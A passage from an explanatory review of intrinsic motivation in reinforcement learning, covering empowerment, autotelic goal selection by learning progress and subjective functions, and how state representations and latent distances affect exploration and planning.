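Switching policies in the middle of an episode makes the agent practise its skills in the places where it will need them. Ji and colleagues base the skill policy on contrastive successor features, but train the classifier on states many steps apart instead of on single steps. In each environment, they also choose which changes count as outcomes:

| Environment | What counts as an outcome | What the agent learned to do |
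|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a walled arena | The full state (42 numbers) | Walk to the middle, then spread out in different directions |
| The same arena with a ball | The ball's position (2 numbers) | Walk to the ball, then kick it in different directions |
| Gripper with three blocks | The blocks' positions (9 numbers) | Move behind the blocks, then knock them in different directions |
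| *Crafter* | The inventory (12 numbers) | Gather materials, build a crafting table, make tools |

In the robot environments, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, a 2021 method that estimates empowerment using a simplified model of the world. Both older methods are open-loop. In the plain arena, the robot barely moved with either of them. With LatentGCE, it sometimes kicked the ball, but into a corner, where the ball is hard to control. With either method, the robot disturbed the blocks and then failed to stay close to them. Complete code for the older methods wasn't public, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, one of which was unstable. The gap between SEE and the older methods is large, but the original programs might have done somewhat better.

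*Crafter* is the harder test. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing what it can see and carry, and has 17 actions. The game lists 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating a zombie, but the agent never receives a reward for them. After a billion steps, it unlocked 7 or 8 in each episode. The best earlier agent with only intrinsic reward unlocked about 5.5 after the same amount of training.

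Early in training, the agent also learned to respond to enemies at night by building what Ji and colleagues call a house, a shelter of plants and crafting tables. It dodged and killed zombies and skeletons as well. The formula favors these behaviors because a dead agent controls nothing. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. The evidence for the house is a selection of scenes from five training runs, with no count of how often the agent built one. The achievement scores are more reliable because they are averages over 128 new worlds for each run.

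Some control experiments suggest that a good part of SEE's *Crafter* score comes from encouraging extra exploration. SEE's reward for skills includes a term that makes the empowerment estimate a proper lower bound but discourages exploration, so the method leaves the term out at first and phases it in. The agent unlocked more than nine achievements when Ji and colleagues left the term out throughout training, and far fewer when they included it from start to finish. Without the term, however, the agent's scores no longer measured empowerment.

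A high estimate of empowerment can also be misleading. In the plain arena, a more flexible classifier gave a higher estimate, yet the robot did less, probably because the classifier could recognise skills from tiny movements. With the ball, the same change cut the floor squares the ball reached from 539 to 280, out of 576. In the robot environments, Ji and colleagues add noise to the states when they train the classifier, so that only larger differences count.

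The experimenters restricted empowerment in *Crafter* to the inventory to keep the agent from seeking control over its health, hunger and thirst. Otherwise, a skill that lowered the agent's own health would have counted as a form of control. The restriction is sensible, but many of the achievements require collecting or making things, which changes the inventory, so the experimenters had already pointed the agent toward much of what the score measures.

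### Staying at the desk

Once the agent in the building has reached the desk, it can stay there forever. Belikov observes that an agent seeking empowerment may remain in a small area if it can switch among many states there. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, found an extreme case in a simulated world with walls, deadly lava and ice on which the agent slid at random. The only way out of the first room was a narrow gap beside the lava. An agent seeking empowerment stayed in its starting state for all 10,000 steps and never died. An agent seeking information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice and often slid into the lava. The empowerment agent looked only one action ahead, and it might have left the room if it had looked further.

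Salge and colleagues accept that empowerment isn't designed for exploring. They see it as a complement to curiosity, a way to pick out good states once the agent knows how its world works. On this view, an agent that waits at the desk until somebody needs something is doing what it should. This is a good reply if requests will come, but if none ever do, the agent's preparation serves no purpose.

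Adding curiosity gives the agent a reason to move. When Mantiuk and colleagues rewarded the sum of information gain and empowerment, the agent explored most of the world and avoided the ice as soon as it recognised it. In the building, the agent would choose the workshop, with 3 bits of empowerment, over the desk, with 4, as long as it expected to gain more than 1 bit of information there. A plain sum gives a bit of information the same weight as a bit of control, but other weightings are possible, and somebody has to choose one.

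*Active Inference* goes further and argues that empowerment needn't be a separate aim, because an agent that explores to improve its beliefs also learns more about what it can control. Such exploration may lead the agent to discover the desk, but it doesn't by itself give it a reason to be there when a request arrives.

Ji and colleagues' agent leaves its promising state after 100 steps and uses its skills, a sequence they describe as gathering empowerment and then spending it. However, the experimenters set when the agent switched, and the skill was random, so the agent never had to decide whether it had enough options or when to use one.

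### Control over things that don't matter

Adding a metre-long slider that is connected to nothing would make the closet score higher than the desk, if the agent can set the slider to the millimetre and sense the result. The agent would then have about 1,000 positions to choose from, or 10 bits. With movements and sensors a thousand times finer, the slider would provide 20 bits. The desk's switches can let a visitor in, but the formula adds nothing extra for that. It also treats control over doors and control over people the same way.

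The formula can undervalue important places in the same way. The closet might hold the building's only first-aid kit and still score 1 bit. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a state that offers few options, even if a person wants that state.

The defence of novelty and curiosity, that an agent without a task can't know what will matter, also applies to seeking control. If every outcome is equally likely to be requested, it makes sense for the agent to be where the most outcomes are available. But requests are rarely spread so evenly. If 90% of them concern the desk's 16 settings and 10% concern the slider, the agent should wait at the desk, even though the slider has over 60 times as many positions.

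The usual remedy is to limit what counts as an outcome. Shah and colleagues include a "sensor" in their formula that selects the parts of the state the agent should try to control, and the inventory played this role in *Crafter*. If the sensor covers only lights and doors, the slider is worth nothing and the desk again scores highest. But by choosing the sensor, a designer has again made much of the choice about which states the agent seeks.

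An agent that measures empowerment by its present skills also gives little weight to control it is about to gain. In the workshop, it now reaches its target in 40% of attempts, up from 10%, and more practice might raise that to 100%. At the desk it already succeeds every time, so practising there would not improve its control.

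## The view that the agent should practise goals just within its reach

To get better at reaching the workshop's target, the agent has to make that target its goal, try for it many times and track how often it succeeds. Researchers call an agent that sets goals for itself autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

One reason to build such agents is that once a novelty or curiosity bonus has faded, nothing preserves an agent's ability to return to the closet on request unless it has a goal-conditioned policy. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* therefore separates rewards for gaining knowledge from rewards for learning skills. Rewards for learning skills give the agent a repertoire that a person can later ask it to use.

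Another argument is that some skills are too hard to learn by practising only those skills. A child who practised only using a rake would almost never succeed, but one who also practised reaching and grasping would learn to use it in stages. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, tested this in a two-dimensional simulation, in the game *Minecraft* and on a humanoid robot. Agents that chose goals involving many objects learned to control a particular object far more efficiently than agents that explored only that object. They also explored about as efficiently as agents that followed an expert's sequence of goals.

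### Trying, failing and relabelling

An autotelic agent with a goal-conditioned policy repeats five steps:

1. Observe the starting state and choose a goal.
2. Try to reach the goal, and store every state and action along the way.
3. Go back over the stored attempts and replace some of their goals with states the agent actually reached.
4. Score the attempts against these goals and update the policy.
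5. Update the records that guide the next choice of goal.

Step 3 is called hindsight relabelling. Forestier and colleagues describe a learner that tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left. The attempt fails, but the learner can use it as a good example of how to push the object to the left. This works because the goal affects the reward but not how the object responds to a push, so the record stays accurate under a new goal.

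Relabelling helps most when success is rare. When the agent succeeded 10% of the time in the workshop, 100 attempts gave it 10 rewards and 90 zeros. After relabelling, each of those 90 failures can serve as a success at reaching some other state. But relabelling can't teach the agent about states it has never reached, so it still needs goals that lead it somewhere new. Relabelling can also mislead the agent when outcomes are random, because an action that once led to a state by luck may look like a reliable way to get there.

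### Choosing what to practise

The simplest rule is to choose goals uniformly, so that the agent spends a fifth of its practice in each of the five rooms. It already succeeds in at least 90% of its attempts in four of them, so practising there would do little to raise its success rates. In a larger goal space, most of the practice might go to goals that are trivial or impossible.

Another rule favours goals of intermediate difficulty. A 2018 method called GoalGAN trains a neural network to generate goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always. A related method learns several estimates of the agent's chance of reaching each goal and picks goals for which the estimates differ. This works because the estimates tend to be similar for goals the agent always or never reaches.

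A third rule favours learning progress, measured here as the change in the agent's success rate. If the intermediate range runs from 10% to 90% success, the rules divide the agent's practice like this:

| Room | Success, earlier → now | Uniform | Intermediate difficulty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 100% → 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Closet | 90% → 90% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Room with a screen | 95% → 95% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
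| Workshop | 10% → 40% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Control desk | 100% → 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty rule can keep the agent practising a goal at which it can't improve. Suppose the closet door jams one time in ten, whatever the agent does. The agent will then succeed 90% of the time forever, and half of its practice will go to the closet. Choosing goals by learning progress avoids this because a success rate set by chance stops changing.

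Many systems use the absolute value of progress, so the agent also practises goals it is getting worse at. This brings it back to skills it is forgetting. One variant multiplies progress by the failure rate, which favours goals the agent is further from mastering. The workshop then scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

Progress is hard to measure from a few attempts. If the agent had tried the workshop's target ten times at each measurement, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two success rates by about 18 percentage points, so a measured rise of 30 points would be weak evidence of learning. Progress also can't distinguish a goal the agent has never reached from an impossible one, because neither shows any. Agents therefore usually spend part of their practice on goals chosen uniformly at random.

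*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) compares the three rules on 256 goals in *Craftax*, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine floors. The goals ranged from ones within immediate reach to ones that require a long series of earlier steps. Agents that chose goals by absolute learning progress for 80% of their practice, and uniformly at random for the rest, reached more of the goals than agents that used either of the other rules. The result held for two kinds of agent, so it is fairly good evidence for the progress rule, though only in one game.

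### Planning Exploratory Goals

These rules score a goal by how well the agent does at it, but Hu and colleagues score it by what the agent could discover after trying for it. Their method, Planning Exploratory Goals (PEG), builds on an agent called LEXA, which trains two policies inside a world model. The exploration policy earns reward where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, as in Plan2Explore. The goal-reaching policy earns reward for reducing the estimated number of steps left. LEXA alternates between episodes in which it explores and episodes in which it pursues a goal drawn at random from the states it has recorded.

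PEG replaces the random goals. As in Go-Explore, each training episode has a Go phase, in which the goal-reaching policy tries for a goal $g$, and an Explore phase, in which the exploring policy takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. Each takes half of the episode. PEG looks for the goal that makes the second phase most informative:

$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{s_T\sim p(\cdot\mid g)}\big[V^E(s_T)\big],\qquad V^E(s_T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+T_E}\gamma^{\,t-T-1}\,r^E_t\Big].$$

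Here $s_T$ is the state at the end of the Go phase, and $p(\cdot\mid g)$ describes where the present policy tends to end up when given goal $g$. The exploration value $V^E$ is the discounted exploration reward $r^E$ the agent can expect over the $T_E$ steps of the Explore phase. To find a good goal, PEG does the following:

1. Draw 2,000 candidate goals at random from all the states the agent could describe.
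2. Run the goal-reaching policy toward each one inside the world model, and note where it ends.
3. Score each candidate by the exploration value of that end state.
4. Draw new candidates near those with high scores, and repeat for five rounds in all.

This resembles an ordinary planner's search, except that it searches over goals instead of actions, so the size of the search doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

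The formula scores a goal by the state the agent would reach when aiming for it, so the best goal may be a familiar state or even an impossible one. Suppose exploring from the far end of the workshop is worth 10 and exploring from the hallway is worth 1. If the goal is a spot at the far end, the half-trained policy gets there in half of its attempts and otherwise stays in the hallway, so the goal scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If the goal is a point inside the wall beyond the workshop, the policy heads for it more directly and reaches the far end in eight attempts out of ten, so the goal scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. PEG therefore chooses the point inside the wall.

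Hu and colleagues tested PEG in four simulated environments. None of the agents knew the test goals during training.

| Environment | Numbers in a state | Steps in an episode | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 2 | 50 | Reach the far corner |
| Two-legged walker | 9 | 150 | Stand 7 or 12 metres to either side of the start |
| Four-legged "ant" in a maze | 29 | 500 | Reach the middle hallway and the farthest room |
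| Robot arm with three blocks | 14 | 150 | Stack the blocks into a tower |

PEG did better than the other methods in all four environments, and its lead was larger in the harder ones. On the block tower, it succeeded about 30% of the time, while the other methods, including LEXA with its random goals and MEGA with goals at the frontier of what the agent had reached, stayed close to 0%. Halfway through training in the ant maze, the agent had visited states in the farthest part of the maze about 68,000 times with PEG and about 3,000 times with MEGA.

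Hu and colleagues made the comparison fair by rebuilding MEGA on the same world model as PEG and giving it the same Explore phase. Their version did better than the original program, which never succeeded in the ant maze or at stacking. They also tested a version of PEG that could choose only among states the agent had already recorded. It did worse in the ant maze, so goals outside the agent's experience, some of them inside walls, contributed to the result. A version without the Explore phase never succeeded in that maze.

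An agent that sets itself poor goals while collecting experience can do worse than one that sets none. One agent collected experience only by exploring, as in Plan2Explore, and learned to reach goals entirely inside its world model. It did better than LEXA with random goals and, in the walker environment, better than MEGA.

PEG picks goals for the discoveries they lead to, without considering whether practising them would improve the policy. Hu and colleagues accept that harder tasks may call for goals chosen to improve it. When their agent began to stack three blocks, it became slightly worse at picking up one block and stacking two. A rule based on absolute progress would have sent it back to practise those easier tasks.

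### Subjective functions

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) treats choosing a goal as a decision problem one level above reaching it. At the upper level, the state includes the agent's condition, such as what it can already do, and each action is the choice of a goal. At the lower level, the agent earns a reward of 1 when it is at the chosen goal and 0 otherwise. A subjective function scores each choice of goal. The score depends on the agent, so the same goal can be a good choice for a beginner and a poor one for an expert.

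Gershman proposes five criteria for a good subjective function:

1. The agent should come to master much of the goal space, without cycling among a few goals.
2. It should expand efficiently, by taking on achievable goals and moving on once it has mastered them.
3. The function should reuse calculations the agent already makes in order to reach goals.
4. The agent should not be able to raise its score by deceiving itself.
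5. The result should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

Choosing the goal with the highest expected reward fails the first criterion, because the agent would keep going to the hallway. Gershman's alternative is expected prediction error, which favours goals where the agent will do better than it expects. Let $\hat V_g(s)$ be the agent's estimate of its expected reward for goal $g$ from state $s$. The prediction error at each step is

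$$\delta_t=R_g(s_t)+\gamma\hat V_g(s_{t+1})-\hat V_g(s_t),$$

which is the reward the agent receives plus the change in its expectations. The score of a goal is the expected discounted sum of these errors. Each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving

$$U_g(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\delta_t\Big]=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s),$$

the true value minus the estimated value.

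Suppose the agent now succeeds in 40% of its attempts in the workshop but still estimates its chance of success at 10%. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that an attempt ends when the agent succeeds. In a successful attempt, the estimate might rise from 0.1 to 0.5 when the agent picks up the right tool, before it receives the reward of 1. The errors of 0.4 and 0.5 add up to 0.9. In a failed attempt, the errors add up to −0.1, because the agent expected 0.1 and got nothing. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which equals the actual success rate minus the estimate (0.4 − 0.1). The other rooms score 0 if the agent's estimates there are correct, so the agent goes to the workshop.

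The jammed closet door causes no trouble, since an agent that expects to succeed 90% of the time and does so gets no surprise on average. But if the agent forgot part of a skill, so that its success at the desk fell from 100% to 70% while its estimate stayed at 100%, the desk would score −0.3 and the agent would avoid it. Gershman counts this avoidance as an advantage, because seeking bad surprises can leave an agent in harmful states. It is a drawback, though, for an agent meant to maintain its skills, and absolute learning progress handles this case better.

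A more serious difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the true value. If it did, it could correct its estimate, and the score would drop to 0. Once the estimate for the workshop reaches 40%, its score under the present policy is 0, even though further practice might raise success to 100%. The agent therefore needs to forecast which goals will surprise it, and Gershman acknowledges the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

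Gershman also argues that the rule is hard to game. An agent that declared every state rewarding would soon expect reward everywhere, and its score would fall to 0. An agent that learned slowly in order to keep being surprised would lose real reward, which counts in a second version of the score. That version mixes value and surprise using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha V_g+(1-\alpha)(V_g-\hat V_g)=V_g-(1-\alpha)\hat V_g.$$

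The first argument holds up, but the second is weaker. At the control desk, where the agent always succeeds, an agent with a correct estimate and $\alpha=0.5$ scores 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that keeps its estimate at 0, and so is still surprised each time the switches work, scores 1. Slow learning might also reduce its success, but even at 60% it would score 0.6, which is still more than 0.5. Gershman suggests that people may differ in $\alpha$ and so in how easily they deceive themselves.

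The agent could also invent endless trivial goals, such as standing in the hallway with its arm at 31 degrees, then at 32. If the estimate for each new goal starts at 0, each one brings a surprise of nearly 1. An estimate that generalises from one angle to the next would prevent this. A designer could also keep the part of the agent that chooses goals from influencing how the estimates are learned. With both safeguards the rule would be fairly hard to game, but the formula itself includes neither.

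### Practising for goals nobody has described

A goal-conditioned policy is of little use when nobody can describe the goal in a form it can use. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trains a policy that is not given its goal as an input. The policy must discover the goal from the rewards it gets over a series of episodes, using its memory of earlier episodes.

This changes what counts as a difficult goal. Pappalardo defines difficulty as the failure rate over the last few episodes, ignoring the early ones, in which the agent is finding out what to do. If the agent fails in its first ten episodes and then succeeds in eight of the next ten, the difficulty is 0.2, whereas a test on the first attempt would have given 1. A second policy searches each environment for goals that a network predicts will be hard, and the agent samples its practice goals from those with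 a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.

The tests used small grid worlds of four or six rooms with hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. After 20 episodes in a new world, the trained policy had reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or a policy trained with DIAYN, the skill-discovery method. Measuring difficulty after the agent had adapted worked better than measuring it on the first attempt, and the advantage grew as the worlds became harder. However, the policy still earned no reward on 60% of the tasks in two of the three sets of worlds.

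### Goals that help with other goals

An agent may benefit from practising a goal it cares little about because it will need the skill later. Pappalardo and colleagues show that always choosing the goal with the most expected progress is the best policy if three conditions hold: all goals matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practising one doesn't change how much the agent can learn afterwards. The last two conditions rarely hold. In *Craftax*, for example, learning to gather wood lets an agent start learning to make tools.

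The experimenters use a large language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to forecast these effects before training begins. They give it descriptions of the game, the agent and the 256 goals, and ask whether learning one goal would help the agent reach or learn another. They also ask which goals the agent should already be able to reach before practising a given goal is likely to help. To score each link between goals, they ask each question five times, with the goals in a different order each time, and use the share of positive answers as the link's strength.

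Leaving out some rescaling, the score of a goal $m$ is

$$S(m)=\sqrt{|LP(m)|}\,\big[w(m)+D(m)\big],$$

where $LP$ is recent learning progress, $w$ is how much the goal matters in itself, and $D$ adds up the importance of the goals it should help with. A direct link on which all five answers agree counts for 0.3, and a chain of two such links counts for 0.09. Suppose that only collecting 64 pieces of wood matters. Collecting 32 pieces has no importance of its own, but its link to the target gives it a positive score as soon as the agent starts to improve at it. A tenth of the agent's practice goes to goals at which it rarely or never succeeds but for which the answers to the second question suggest it is ready.

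After about 1.5 billion steps with a single target, agents that used the forecasts reached the dungeon in 44% of episodes, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. Agents guided by learning progress alone succeeded in 2%, 0% and 0%. Agents that practised only the target never succeeded at any of the three tasks, which supports Forestier and colleagues' argument about learning in stages.

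This test put the agents guided by learning progress alone at a disadvantage, because only the target mattered. They had no reason to prefer one of the other 255 goals over another, so they chose among them at random. The test that weighted all 256 goals equally was fairer. In that test, the forecasts sped up learning at first, but both kinds of agent ended up succeeding about equally often. The forecasts had a lasting benefit only for agents that could use skills they had already learned as parts of new ones. Those agents succeeded in 31.3% of attempts with the forecasts and 25.5% without.

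The forecasts needn't be very accurate. Agents kept some of the benefit when the experimenters shuffled the goal names in the model's answers about which goals help with others. But in some successful runs, the shuffled links happened to favour a useful goal, such as making a wooden pickaxe before placing a furnace.

### Who supplies the goals

An agent can choose well among goals and still depend on a designer to list them. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained an autotelic agent called CARL to experiment with Lenia, a simulated grid of cells, each holding a number between 0 and 1 that rises or falls depending on its neighbours. Under some rules, the cells form solitons, patterns that keep their shape and often glide across the grid like small organisms. At each step, CARL can raise or lower the values in one small patch, or do nothing.

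At the start of each episode, CARL draws a goal uniformly from a space its designers defined. The goal consists of a target for the total of all the cells, called the mass, a cost for each intervention, and one of 85 rules for how the cells change. The reward at each step is

$$r=-\sqrt{\frac{|M-\tau|}{N}}-c\cdot[\text{intervened}],$$

where $M$ is the mass, $\tau$ the target mass, $N$ the number of cells, $c$ the cost of intervening, and the bracket equals 1 if CARL intervened and 0 if it didn't. With 4,096 cells and a cost of 0.1, one intervention costs as much as a mass that is off by about 41. The cheapest way to hold the mass steady is to create a pattern that maintains itself, so CARL learned to make solitons although no goal mentioned them. It did so more often than any of the simple rules the experimenters tried, including ones that added or removed mass whenever the total was off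 target.

A second version of CARL practised steering solitons in chosen directions. Its average alignment with the target direction, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for solitons and directions like those it had practised and 0.76 when both were new. People could then guide a soliton through a maze by changing CARL's goal while the soliton moved.

Cvjetko and colleagues concede that the goals and rewards reflect their own knowledge of what makes Lenia interesting. They chose a target mass because they expected it to lead to solitons. Someone who didn't know that solitons existed would have had less reason to choose it. CARL couldn't have added a new kind of goal.

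In Pappalardo's grid worlds, results depended heavily on what the goals described. In one version, a goal specified how many objects of each kind the world should contain. In another, it specified the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid. The training method was otherwise the same. On a later test that involved unlocking a door, the first version earned an average of 0.75 and the second 0.02. In a large empty room the second did better, with 0.53 against 0.23, although results there varied widely between runs.

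Defenders reply that agents can learn goal spaces too. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes systems that, like Skew-Fit, generate goals from what the agent has seen, and others that learn how to judge whether they have reached a goal. Such goals usually stay close to what the agent has already experienced, but language can help an agent go further. IMAGINE recombines parts of sentences that describe goals it has encountered, so an agent that knows "light the workshop" and "lock the closet" could set itself the goal of lighting the closet. In tests, inventing goals this way improved both exploration and performance on new goals.

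Cvjetko and colleagues add that science always draws on expertise, and suggest intrinsic rewards and automatically designed tasks for cases where nobody knows what to look for. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A learned goal space still depends on what the agent's sensors record, and a goal stated in words depends on the vocabulary someone has given the agent. For example, an agent with words only for lights, doors and rooms can't set itself the goal of warming the building.

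## Which differences between high-dimensional states should count

To seek rare states, an agent needs a way to tell whether two observations show the same state. In the building example, the agent counts visits by room, but an agent with a camera receives only images. An agent's representation is how it describes states and measures the distance between them. Researchers disagree about how much the representation matters. Some hope that a general rule, such as seeking novelty or control, is enough, because the agent can learn a suitable representation as it goes. Others think the agent's choice of states depends mostly on the representation, whatever rule it uses.

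Counted as a room, the room with the screen of static has 25 visits and a novelty bonus of 0.2. Now suppose the agent keeps the same bonus rule but counts each exact image as a state, and the screen fills 2,000 pixels that are each black or white at random. The screen can show about $10^{602}$ patterns, so no image ever recurs, and every look at it earns the bonus for a first visit, $1/\sqrt{1}=1$. If images in the other rooms do recur, the closet's bonus is still 0.5, so the agent goes to the screen and stays there.

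Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, produced this failure in a simulated building where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used NovelD, which gives a bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode. It worked well until they added a little random noise to every observation. After that, no state occurred twice, and the method failed completely.

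### Pixels, features and steps

Comparing images by how many pixels differ would not solve this. Here are three invented pairs of views from the building, each an image of 4,096 pixels:

| Pair of views | Pixels that differ | Actions needed to get from one to the other |
|---|---|---|
| The static screen at two moments | 1,000 | 0 |
| A workshop cabinet locked, then unlocked with a key from the closet | 10 | 40 |
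| The entrance locked, then unlocked from the control desk | 10 | 1 |

The two views of the static differ the most in their pixels, although nothing that matters has changed. The two views of the cabinet look almost identical but are 40 actions apart.

Pixel distance also gives too much weight to large objects. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm, which dominates the distance to a goal image. If a cup covers 20 pixels and the arm covers 600, a misplaced cup changes at most 40 pixels, while a misplaced arm can change up to 1,200. A planner that compares pixels would correct the arm's position before the cup's.

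One remedy is to compress each image into a latent state from which a second network, the decoder, can redraw it. This keeps the description short but doesn't remove the bias toward large things, because the decoder's error adds up over pixels, and the static affects 2,000 of them while the cabinet's lock affects only 10. The Dreamer agents that Keller and colleagues use also train the latent states to be predictable, which works against storing the static.

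Another remedy is to keep only what helps predict the agent's own actions, as in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. The lock then matters, because a change in it shows that the agent turned the key. Burda and colleagues compared such features with raw pixels, compressed images and the outputs of a fixed random network, under the same curiosity rule. They point out that pixels lose no information but are hard to learn from, while random features are stable but may leave out something important. Features learned from actions keep changing during training, so the reward changes with them.

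Features that identify actions don't necessarily give useful distances, because their training only compares observations one step apart. Jiang and colleagues showed this in a 17-by-17 spiral maze. They trained several distance measures on 100 walks of 50 steps and mapped the distance from one square to all the others. With features that identify actions, the distance did not grow smoothly along the spiral. A classifier that judged whether two squares were within a few steps of each other worked nearby but could hardly tell distant squares apart.

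Their own measure, temporal distance, reflects how long the agent takes to get from one state to another. For states $x$ and $y$ it is

$$d(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid y)}{p(y\mid x)},$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that an agent starting at $x$ is at $y$ at a random later time, with sooner times more likely. If $p(y\mid y)$ is 0.20 and $p(y\mid x)$ is 0.05, the distance is $\ln 4\approx 1.4$. If $p(y\mid x)$ is only 0.01, the distance is $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. A network learns this distance by telling pairs of states from the same episode from pairs matched at random. The pattern of the static doesn't help with that, so the network has no reason to record it.

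The agent's reward is the temporal distance from its current state to the nearest state it has already visited in the episode. With this reward, it kept learning in the noisy rooms and did better there than agents that used features learned from actions. In the hardest maze without noise, it needed about half as many steps as NovelD.

Temporal distance is an imperfect guide to which differences matter, though. One press of a switch at the control desk unlocks the entrance, so the temporal distance between the locked and unlocked states is small, but the difference matters a lot to a visitor waiting outside. Temporal distance also depends on how the agent currently behaves, so the state in which the cabinet is unlocked seems further away until the agent learns where to find the key.

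### Why latent distance can mislead a planner

The choice of distance matters just as much once an agent has a target. Choosing actions by latent distance works only if the target is easier to reach from states that are closer to it in latent space.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, checked this for a copy of LeWorldModel, the world model of Maes and colleagues, in a world of two rooms joined by a door. The planner reached 94% of targets 25 steps away but only 26% of targets 100 steps away. Singh compared the actual distance between pairs of positions with their distance in latent space:

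| Actual distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance hardly changes once the actual distance exceeds about 80 units, and it falls at the longest distances. An agent can therefore improve its score by moving away from the target. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the agent finished further from the target than it had started.

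The model predicted well enough for planning. Seventy-five steps ahead, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The latent states also contained the information the planner needed, since a linear formula could recover the agent's position from them almost perfectly. When Singh replaced latent distance with the distance between these recovered positions, success on the far targets rose from 26% to 88%. With a network that estimated the number of steps between two states, success reached 98%.

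The network estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the linear formula did, but it planned better because it accounted for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, its estimate was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them, while latent distance was 4% lower.

With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, however, the ranking of the two repairs changed. Success rose from 14% to 70% with recovered positions, but only to 34% with the network. That world model predicted less accurately, and the network gave poor estimates for its predicted states. Singh tested one small world, with one training run per model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) supports the diagnosis in another two-room test. Once planners used a learned estimate of how hard the target was to reach, most of them succeeded nearly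 every time, even though they searched in very different ways.

### Three ways to repair the score

Mylonas and Spyropoulos leave the encoder and world model unchanged and train a small network, the adapter, that transforms latent states before the planner compares them. Their method relies on the fact that raw latent distance is usually a good guide close to the target:

1. Start the agent near the target and let it plan with raw latent distance.
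2. Record its attempts, and cut out any loops from the successful ones.
3. Train the adapter so that later observations in a successful attempt score as closer to the target than earlier ones.
4. Start the agent a little further away, plan with the new score, and repeat.

If $c_{\text{early}}$ and $c_{\text{late}}$ are the scores of an earlier and a later observation, where lower is better, the training loss is

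$$\max\{0,\ m+c_{\text{late}}-c_{\text{early}}\}.$$

If the margin $m$ is 0.1, the earlier score is 0.5 and the later score is 0.6, the loss is 0.2. The loss falls to zero once the later score is at least 0.1 below the earlier one. The method also uses failed attempts, ranking their observations by how close they come to successful routes.

In the world with a wall and a doorway, the agent succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, up from 27. Most of the gain came when the target was in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a U-shaped maze, they rose from 41 to 48 out of 50. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the wall and doorway without retraining the adapter. When they compared pairs of positions, the one with the shorter route had the better score in 85.8% of pairs, up from 71.9%. They did not test whether the agent could reach targets in these new layouts.

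The method needs a success signal and starting states around each target. The agent made 6,121 attempts to learn the score for a ball with two coordinates. A robot arm with many joints could need far more, because the number of starting states grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

In *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026) train the world model so that a plan scores steadily worse the further it strays from a route that reaches the target. They take a recorded route, add three levels of random error to its actions, and calculate how far each altered route deviates from the original. The training loss requires the route that deviates more to score worse by at least half the difference in deviation. If two routes deviate by 0.2 and 1.0, the second must score at least 0.4 worse.

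On recordings from six kinds of robot, the average error in the planned direction was 7.6°, compared with 20.3° for a version of DINO-WM with the same encoder. Adding the ranking loss to an otherwise finished model reduced the error from 9.1° to 7.6°, so most of the improvement came from other changes to the model.

A related experiment shows that a representation must do more than tell plans apart. Chahe and colleagues trained a version to separate the result of the recorded actions from the results of the same actions in a different order, and its error rose from 9.1° to 13.8°. Reordered actions often lead to nearly the same place, but the training pushed their results apart as strongly as any others. The ranking loss also has a weakness, because a good alternative route deviates from the recorded one too.

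Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replace the distance with an estimate of how likely the target is to follow from the actions. Their model, S-JEPA, learns to remove random noise from future latent states, given the actions that led to them. To score a plan, the planner adds noise to the target $g$ at several levels $\tau$ and measures how well the model restores it:

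$$E(a\mid g)=\sum_\tau \lambda_\tau\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(g_\tau,\tau\mid c,a)-g\rVert^2.$$

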